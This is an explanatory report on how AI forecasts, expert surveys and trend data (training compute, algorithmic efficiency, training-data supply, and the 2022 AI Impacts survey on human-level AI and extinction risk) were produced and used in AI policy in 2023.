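# Forecasts, expert surveys and trend data in AI policy after ChatGPT

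## The numbers that were ready when ChatGPT appeared

Forecasts, expert surveys and trend data are ways of putting numbers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters estimate the probability or date of a future event, and surveyors ask people who work in the field for their estimates. Trend data are measurements taken over time, such as how much computation developers use to train their largest models. Few people outside the field had much use for such numbers until late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT. Within a year, governments in London, Washington and Brussels were drafting policy for the most capable AI systems. Officials and journalists could get figures quickly because a few very small organisations had already gathered them or had nearly finished.

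### From ChatGPT to the last Senate forum

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in March 2023 British ministers still thought it premature to regulate the models underneath such products. Around the same time the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 30 May Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an international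 AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required American developers to report training runs for systems more advanced than any then in existence. The summit met at Bletchley Park two days later, and China and the United States both endorsed its declaration. By then Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had begun a series of nine closed forums on AI for senators. The last met on 6 December 2023, the same week that negotiators in Brussels settled the main terms of the AI Act.

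### Four small organisations

Epoch, now Epoch AI, began in April 2022 as an effort to compile data on AI models, including how much computation went into training each one. By the time of its *2022 impact report*, it had 13 staff, the equivalent of nine full-time workers, and had received $1.96 million from a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

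Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Up to the end of 2023, about $9.07 million of the listed money came from Open Philanthropy and $100,000 from the researcher Carl Shulman, so Open Philanthropy provided 99 per cent. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* included a plan to find one or two more funders "to solidify the independence and continuity of the organization". Epoch has found several since, but by October 2026 Open Philanthropy still accounted for roughly 96 per cent of the listed total. Epoch also has contracts with companies and public bodies, but does not publish their value there.

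A sceptic could fairly say that Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI, was paying for the evidence that AI was advancing rapidly. Epoch answers that it does not lobby or recommend policies and that it publishes most of its work. Its former staff don't seem to share a single agenda either. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, notes that one co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, while another left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which builds data for automating people's jobs. The one lapse Sevilla admits there involved a different funder, OpenAI, which had commissioned a mathematics benchmark from Epoch. Epoch disclosed this only to contributors who asked. Open Philanthropy's money seems more likely to have shaped which questions Epoch took up than the answers it reached, though readers in 2023 had no easy way of telling.

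Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers have long argued that advanced AI could be fatal to humanity. On its home page, AI Impacts describes public discussion of the subject as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility" and proposes to improve it by assembling evidence. AI Impacts thus expected from the start that evidence would make these worries more credible.

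AI Impacts grew from two to seven full-time staff in 2022 (Stewart and Grace, December 2022). That year it produced, among other things, a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, a literature review on the mental abilities of honeybees, an essay by Grace arguing that people should take slowing AI down more seriously, and Grace's list of counterarguments to the basic case for AI as an existential risk. Paying the survey's participants cost about $30,000. The FTX Future Fund was expected to cover this, but the money never came because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy gave $364,893 for three months' work. At the end of the year AI Impacts had enough money for five to eight months. By October 2023, when its survey was circulating widely, it listed four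 full-time staff.

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Two physicists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, and the data scientist Max Wainwright started it in 2015. Its early questions included whether 2016 would be the hottest year on record and whether anyone would soon find evidence of aliens, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million, hoping for better planning tools against "extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". In *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, the chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, reported that staff numbers had doubled and that users had made more than a million predictions. Specialist work on AI was only starting when Metaculus (2022) announced an AI forecasting team that September, with one newly promoted lead and three advertised vacancies.

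The Forecasting Research Institute launched in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT, with a core team of six. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute announced that by then it had run a tournament on threats to humanity with over 200 participants, though it had yet to report the results. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records two Open Philanthropy grants totalling $6,305,675 over three years.

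So one grant-maker backed all four, awarding roughly $14 million in 2022. There were also personal ties to campaigning. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017) mention that Aguirre, of Metaculus, was also a founder of the institute, which published the pause letter. The four sets of numbers were therefore not fully independent. On the other hand, Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 prize for the tournament's write-up even though the tournament's superforecasters were much less alarmed about AI than its AI specialists.

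### Reading the numbers

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the training compute is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk, and this model would use more than eight times that amount.

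Surveys and forecasts raise a different problem, which is how to summarise many answers in one number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 12 and 80 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent, and the mean, or average, is 20 per cent. A journalist could accurately report either. The mean is much higher because of the one answer of 80, but the median would still be 5 if that person had answered 13.

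A pooled forecast is a single figure computed from many people's forecasts. If three people give an event chances of 20, 30 and 70 per cent, the plain average is 40 per cent. A platform may give more weight to people who have been right before. If the third person has a poor record and gets half the weight of the others, the pooled figure falls to (20 + 30 + 35) ÷ 2.5, or 34 per cent.

Such weights depend on track records, which require questions that resolve. Anyone can check a forecast of this year's temperature once the year ends, but nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction by 2100. The institute's founders counted this among the main gaps in the science of forecasting and proposed studying reciprocal scoring as one remedy. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn points for predicting what another skilled group will answer. This rewards careful thought about what other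 careful people believe, but it does not show that any of them are right.

### What officials do with research

Scholars of policymaking have long doubted that an official simply has a question, looks up the research, weighs it and decides. Davies and Nutley (2015) criticise this account as too rational and too linear. The usual alternative distinguishes three uses of research. Instrumental use means acting on a finding to settle a particular decision. For example, a drafter who needs a cut-off for a reporting rule looks up how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP and sets the cut-off accordingly. Conceptual use, which is slower and harder to see, means that research changes how someone thinks about an issue. A minister who studies a chart of rising compute starts to think of AI as growing along a curve, though no immediate decision follows. Symbolic use means citing evidence for a position already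 held, as when a legislator who wants a new agency quotes a survey to support it.

Much of this goes back to Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how federal officials used social research. Her 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed seven meanings of "use", which the three-way scheme condenses. Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them in time and do not offend strong political interests. When a study did affect a decision directly, the decision was usually minor. Weiss thought ideas mostly reached government by gradually changing how people thought, a process she called enlightenment. That name is too generous, because sensational findings spread the same way, often faster than sound ones.

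In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied immigration policy, divides symbolic use into two kinds. Knowledge is legitimizing when an organisation gains standing from being seen to consult experts, and substantiating when it lends weight to a position in a dispute. Boswell counts conceptual use as a form of instrumental use, since research influences policy in both cases. The three-way scheme keeps conceptual and instrumental use separate, which suits AI in 2023, when much of the possible influence was on how officials thought about the technology.

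Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, also offers signs for telling the uses apart. Officials who use research instrumentally take a close interest in it and have no particular reason to publicise their use. Those seeking legitimacy publicise it widely, while the people making the decisions have only loose ties to the researchers. Those defending a position publicise it selectively and care more about the conclusion than the method. Boswell developed these signs by studying the European Commission's immigration directorate, chosen knowing that it was likely to show symbolic use, so they are more a guide than a tested instrument. They are also hard to apply to 2023, because Senate hearings and summit papers are meant to be public. Symbolic uses are easy to find in them, while an official who changed a draft after reading Epoch's database may have left no trace.

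### Three claims that travel together

People who cited these numbers in 2023 were usually supporting one of three claims, and often slid from one to another.

The claim that AI is advancing fast is about the present and recent past, so measurements bear on it directly. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind the most capable models was growing fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold over five years. Anyone with the underlying data can recalculate this estimate.

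The claim that general AI may come soon can be compared with surveys and pooled forecasts of when it will arrive. Comparing it with trend data requires an added assumption about how much compute general AI would take. Events will eventually show whether the forecasts were right.

The claim that AI may cause catastrophe depends on what AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and neither can be inferred from the amount of compute. The available numbers were probabilities that experts and forecasters had assigned to their own beliefs, which they had mostly reached by argument.

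A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Someone may accept the compute curve but think general AI is fifty years off, or expect it within a decade but think it will be harmless. Policies also rely on different combinations. The case for regulating only the largest models, as Ritchie and colleagues describe it, rests on rising compute and the possibility that the most capable systems have dangerous abilities, and it doesn't depend on a date for general AI.

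People had argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, with little effect on governments. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a book-length case in *Superintelligence* the same year. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Five years later the British government hosted a summit on the subject. By then officials had numbers to cite, but they had also used ChatGPT themselves and heard warnings from the people building the technology. The statement those people signed in May 2023 contains no figures. The question is whether the numbers made each of the three claims more credible to people who did not already believe it, beyond what ChatGPT and the signatures had done.

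## How compute, algorithms and training data were measured

The claim that AI is advancing fast had the firmest numbers, and the best known came from "AI and Compute", a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published in May 2018. Its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows the compute used to train fifteen well-known AI systems. It starts in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, and ends in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which means that compute had doubled every 3.4 months. OpenAI first gave the figure as 3.5 months, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that wording. It also includes OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law, the long-run trend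 towards denser and faster chips. At the 18-month doubling often quoted for that trend, compute would have grown only twelvefold. AI Impacts added that it had not checked the calculations.

Amodei and Hernandez measured compute largely because it is "unusually quantifiable". They wrote that better algorithms and more data also drive progress, but that both are hard to track. Comparable figures came two years later for algorithms and four years later for the supply of text. Both sets of figures have needed large revisions.

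### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often leave the FLOP total out of their papers, so outsiders reconstruct it from whatever else they disclose.

One way is to count operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. A language model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it processes text in tokens, pieces that average about four-fifths of an English word. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. It then works back through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database, therefore has this formula for language models:

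training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, counting every epoch (a complete pass through the training data). Its training compute was 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The usual published figure, which also appears in the online reference page *Compute FLOPs*, is 3.14 × 10^23, and the difference is due to rounding.

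The other way requires no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures, as its worked example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, the training compute is 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds a day × (1.25 × 10^14) FLOP a second × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

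Utilisation is the least certain part of these compute estimates, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and few developers report how much. Epoch suggests assuming 30 per cent for large language models when no better figure is available. David Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's rate at 25 per cent, so the default would have overestimated its training compute by a fifth. Chips also run faster on less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers did not report which precision they used to train the medical model, and that omission alone made estimates of its compute uncertain by a factor of four.

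Counting operations and working from chip time give similar estimates of training compute where both methods are possible. For AlexNet, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10^17 from five or six days of training on two graphics chips. Epoch AI compared the methods on a few models and found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold growth it reported.

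Epoch counts the compute used to train the final model and leaves out the trial runs before it, partly because developers seldom report them.

### Models whose developers disclose little

Both methods need some facts from the developer, and the leading companies now disclose very few. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the hardware behind it, so Epoch relied on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. Epoch's estimate appears to be roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, since *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's total.

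Epoch AI used to warn that estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 might be off by a factor of five, which would put GPT-4 between 4 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. It now labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that it expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively, nine times out of ten. GPT-4 is its example of a speculative entry, so the range widens to about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Both ranges include the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high.

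For some models, Epoch has little information beyond test scores, so it estimates compute from those scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve from compute to score on each of many benchmarks, then estimates the compute that would explain the undisclosed model's results. Using these estimates to show that compute predicts performance would be circular, so Epoch tells users of the database to exclude such entries from that kind of analysis.

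Public data on training compute has large gaps. After checking leaderboards and searching the news in about fifteen languages, Rahman and colleagues found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by April 2024. They listed another 86 that might belong in that group but whose developers had not disclosed enough to tell. Anthropic's Claude 3 was among the models with unknown compute. Trends based on the known models therefore cover only those whose developers disclosed enough information or whose details leaked.

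A fivefold error in a compute estimate hardly affects a trend that spans many powers of ten, but it can determine whether a particular model falls under a law.

### From a scatter of points to a doubling time

In February 2022, two months before Epoch began, several of its future staff published a much larger version of OpenAI's chart. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s.

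To turn such points into a doubling time, plot the publication date along the bottom and the compute up the side, on a scale where each step up means ten times more. Steady exponential growth then makes a straight line. A regression finds the line that passes closest to the points:

log10(compute) = a + b × year

The slope, b, is the yearly increase in the base-10 logarithm of compute. Compute doubles each time that logarithm rises by 0.301, which is log10(2), so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 ÷ b. With a slope of 0.6, compute grows about fourfold (10^0.6) each year and doubles about every six months.

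Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in step with Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0. They fitted a separate trend to 16 unusually large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used at least a hundred times as much compute as the others, but their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, with a range of 7.7 to 17.1.

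Over five years, a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies compute nearly 1,500 times, while one of 9.9 months multiplies it only 67 times. In 2023, governments were worried about the large models.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the models for the separate line by intuition, then found a statistical cut-off that matched their choice. They said that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise. Earlier estimates had differed even more. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months came from a series that ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Alex Lyzhov extended the series and found that GPT-3, three years later, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of more than two years. Both estimates relied on few points and assumed a single trend, and AlphaGo Zero made the first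 doubling time shorter and the second longer.

The slower rate for large models seems not to have held. By 2024 Epoch had concluded that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate it doubles every five to six months, close to the 2022 rate for ordinary systems. Epoch's director discusses the figure in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research.

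Better chips account for only part of this growth. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, a gain of roughly 40 per cent a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, spending on the largest runs must therefore grow nearly threefold a year, unless companies find savings elsewhere. Amodei and Hernandez had similarly concluded in 2018 that the trend came mainly from researchers using, and paying for, more chips at once. In early 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty would prevent growth from continuing at that pace. Epoch's later measurements show slower, though still very fast, growth.

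In 2025, measuring only the final training run became a problem, because the trial runs that Epoch AI had sensibly left out had come to use much of the compute spent on developing a model. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that year, used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch thought OpenAI had probably spent more compute on developing GPT-5 overall, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes companies testing training recipes in many experiments before they commit to a long run. It contrasts them with Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not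 do markedly better than smaller rivals.

Epoch AI now also counts chips, which are harder to hide than training runs. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch's *Our latest work* lists a November finding that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, had doubled within a single quarter, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. Chip sales can be used to estimate how much compute is available to the industry, but not how much went into any one model.

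### Getting the same result with less compute

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, measures an input to AI progress. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the operations, progress can continue with no increase in compute, so algorithmic progress had to be measured separately.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), both at OpenAI, tracked algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by holding performance constant. They used AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where the right label was among the program's five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They trained a series of newer designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score. GoogleNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, one version of ShuffleNet 21 times less, and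 EfficientNet, the newest, 44 times less. A 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have delivered about an elevenfold gain over the same years.

Hernandez and Brown also combined the two trends. From 2012 to 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times more efficient, so the "effective" compute behind the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold. The measured efficiency gains depend on details of how the models were trained. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown noted that the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer models learn, which often raised the measured gain by two to four times.

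A more basic objection is that measured algorithmic progress depends on the chosen target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that an old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer algorithms look unimpressive. For a hard target, the old design might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms get nearly all the credit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 per cent halves in less than one month.

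Erdil and Besiroglu, both at Epoch, avoided a fixed target. They took the published results of 124 image-recognition models and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from the compute, the number of training images and the year. The part that concerns compute is:

effective compute = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

The logarithm here is natural, and effective compute is also on a logarithmic scale. By these coefficients, one year of progress has the same effect as raising log(compute) by 0.159 ÷ 0.154, or about 1.03, which means multiplying compute by 2.8. The compute needed for the same performance therefore halves in 0.693 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 years, or about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamplings of the data, the halving time averaged nine months, and 95 per cent of the results lay between about 4 and 25 months.

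The range is wide, since a halving time of 4 months means that algorithms cut the compute needed eightfold every year, while one of 25 months means a yearly cut of a little over a quarter. The equation also assumes a constant pace, and Erdil and Besiroglu warned that they could not tell from their data whether the pace had been constant.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" gives an only partly convincing explanation of the gap between its 9-month estimate and Hernandez and Brown's 16-month one. It attributes the gap to their low target, but its own estimate for a target close to AlexNet's level is still under eight months. Its other suggestion seems stronger. Rebuilding old designs with modern software gives them improvements they never had at the time, which shrinks the measured progress.

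Epoch's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level at predicting text had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to the result for images and much more precise. Sevilla, speaking to AXRP, rounded it to a threefold gain a year and checked it against a recent example. The engineer Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for about $700, against an original cost that he guessed at $100,000. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, though cheaper chips must account for some of it.

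*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also co-wrote, placed models on a single scale of capability, estimated from their scores on many tests, and looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The researchers said they had too little data to tell whether algorithms improve faster at some scales of compute than at others.

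| Estimate | What the models had to match | Compute needed halves every | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's score on ImageNet | 16 months | 17 months if the gain was 30-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet, at any level | 9 months | 4 to 25 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | Skill at predicting text | 8 months | 5 to 14 months |
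| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Combined score on many tests | about 4.6 months | |

The third column may partly show acceleration, but the thing measured changed each time, and a general capability score reflects improvements that a text-prediction score does not.

Using these rates to forecast a date for general AI also requires a guess at how much effective compute it would need. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that AI able to take over most economically useful tasks would need between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and crossing that range would take about thirteen years. The growth rates are accurate to within a factor of about two, so the guess about required compute adds far more uncertainty to the date than they do.

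### The text that was supposed to run out

Training data was the last of the three inputs that anyone projected, and that projection went out of date soonest. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared how much text developers were using with how much existed. It came out in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release.

The largest training sets held about 2 × 10^12 words, and training sets were doubling in size about every 16 months. Villalobos and colleagues also made a second projection of demand for data, based on compute. Research on scaling suggested that the best dataset size rises with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about three times the data.

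To estimate the supply of data, they counted "high-quality" text: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages. They estimated the number of words in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of a good training set, as in three existing sets. This gave an estimated stock of 9 × 10^12 words, with a range from 4.6 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^13, growing at 4 or 5 per cent a year.

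A stock 4.5 times the size of the largest dataset leaves room for just over two doublings, which takes nearly three years. This rough calculation suggests the stock would run out in 2025. The full simulation gave earlier median dates, early 2024 from the compute projection and mid-2024 from the historical trend, with upper limits in 2025. Ordinary text was far more plentiful and would last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

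Villalobos and colleagues listed many reasons their forecast could be wrong. Models might learn more from less data, AI-generated text might prove useful for training, and developers might find better ways to select good text. But their stated confidence varied, so accurate quotations could make the forecast sound more or less certain. They wrote in the summary that high-quality text would run out "likely before 2026", in the analysis that it would "almost surely" run out before 2027 if trends continued, and in the conclusion, without qualification, that it "will be exhausted by 2026".

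The error was in the estimate of supply. The 2024 revision of Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion. Two findings explain most of the difference. Carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, and there are far more of them, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these account for a 10- to 25-fold increase, so something else must have contributed to the thirtyfold rise.

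Epoch's new estimate was that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. That date assumes developers balance model size and data to get the best performance from a given amount of compute. Many prefer a smaller model trained on more data, since it costs less to run afterwards. Meta trained one version of Llama 3 on ten times the balanced amount of data. If developers used a hundred times the balanced amount, the text would have run out in 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* adds images, audio and video, and estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, a fiftyfold range.

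The dates forecast in 2022 have passed, and by Epoch's later count there was probably still unused public text at that point. The reasoning that demand grows much faster than supply still holds. The supply estimate was too low by a factor of thirty, but because demand was growing so fast, correcting it delayed the projected date by only about four years.

### Where the figures went

Epoch AI's report on 2023 lists TIME, The Economist, MIT Technology Review and the New York Times among the outlets that had mentioned its work, and Google's February 2023 announcement of its chatbot Bard among the mentions from industry. In that announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the scale of the largest AI computations was doubling every six months, far outpacing Moore's law. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had found a doubling time of six months for ordinary systems and, with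 low confidence, ten months for the largest models. Given the 2024 revision, Pichai's figure was closer to the truth for the largest models than the 2022 estimate, but he couldn't have known that at the time.

TIME made fuller use of the data in August 2023 in "4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down", which drew on Epoch's figures for compute, data and algorithms. The article used them to argue that past growth would continue for a while, as OpenAI had done with its chart in 2018.

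The text projection was used as evidence of a coming data shortage. In April 2024 the New York Times, explaining why technology companies were cutting corners to collect text, cited Epoch for the claim that they could run through the internet's high-quality data as soon as 2026. Epoch revised its projection about two months later, and Nature reported the new figures in its feature *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025). The feature says that usable internet text is growing by less than 10 per cent a year while training sets more than double annually, and projects that training sets will be as large as the stock of usable text around 2028.

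The widely used statistics website Our World in Data bases its chart *Computation used to train notable AI models* on Epoch's database, which grew from over 800 systems in 2023 to more than 3,700. The chart now colours each point by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch estimated it. Most quotations of a single trend line omit this distinction.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, went further and converted compute into dollars. Epoch began a sponsored collaboration with the index in 2023, and Rahman and colleagues referred readers to its 2024 edition for detailed training costs. That edition estimated the compute for GPT-4 at $78 million and for Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million, as evidence that frontier models were becoming far more expensive. Dollar figures are easier to grasp than powers of ten, but they also look more exact. The GPT-4 estimate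 relies on second-hand reports of chips and training time, which is why Epoch's own database labels its GPT-4 entry "speculative".

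## The expert survey and its extinction figure in spring 2023

In spring 2023, people who wanted a number for the risk of an AI catastrophe mostly took it from a survey that AI Impacts had run the previous summer. The survey was usually quoted as finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Within seven weeks, this claim spread from a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco to the New York Times, NBC and TIME. The figure was based on answers from only 162 people, which those who quoted it rarely mentioned.

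### What AI Impacts asked, and whom

The 2022 survey closely repeated one that AI Impacts' researchers had worked on in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It randomly divided the names between its own survey and another group's, then emailed everyone in its share whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17 per cent) replied, some only in part.

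AI Impacts told participants to expect about 15 minutes of questions. To keep the survey that short, the software gave each person a random selection from a much longer list, so most questions had far fewer than 738 respondents.

Many of the questions were about human-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Three of them touched on extinction.

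In the outcomes question, carried over from 2016, participants had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among the 559 people who answered, the median probability for the worst outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 14 per cent. Forty-eight per cent gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

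Katja Grace, who led the survey, worried that "extremely bad" might cover disasters well short of extinction, so she added two more direct questions. The extinction question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 149 people was 5 per cent. The loss-of-control question asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer among 162 people was 10 per cent.

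That is odd, because extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggested that this might be because different people got the two questions. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10%, and a few answers either way can move the median from one to the other. AI Impacts also suggested that a specific story may feel more likely than a general one.

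The "half" in the popular claim fits the loss-of-control question best. Exactly 81 of its 162 respondents gave 10 per cent or more.

### From three guesses to the year 2059

AI Impacts also reported an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2059, assuming nothing badly disrupts science before then. It calculated that year from all the survey responses.

Each participant supplied three pairs of a probability and a time. Half the participants got the probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and had to say how many years each would take. The others got the times and had to supply the probabilities. AI Impacts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100 per cent, with two adjustable settings for how soon and how gradually it climbs. The fit turns three guesses into a probability for every future year.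 Finally, AI Impacts averaged the curves, giving each person equal weight:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that human-level machine intelligence will arrive within t years, and so on for all n respondents. The published date is the point at which F(t) reaches 50 per cent, which in 2022 was 36.6 years away.

Averaging like this gives sceptics a lot of influence. If a fifth of participants see almost no chance before 2100, the other four-fifths must average 62.5 per cent before the combined curve reaches 50 per cent, so the published date is later than most of them would give. Adamczewski (2024) devoted a report, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, to choices of this kind.

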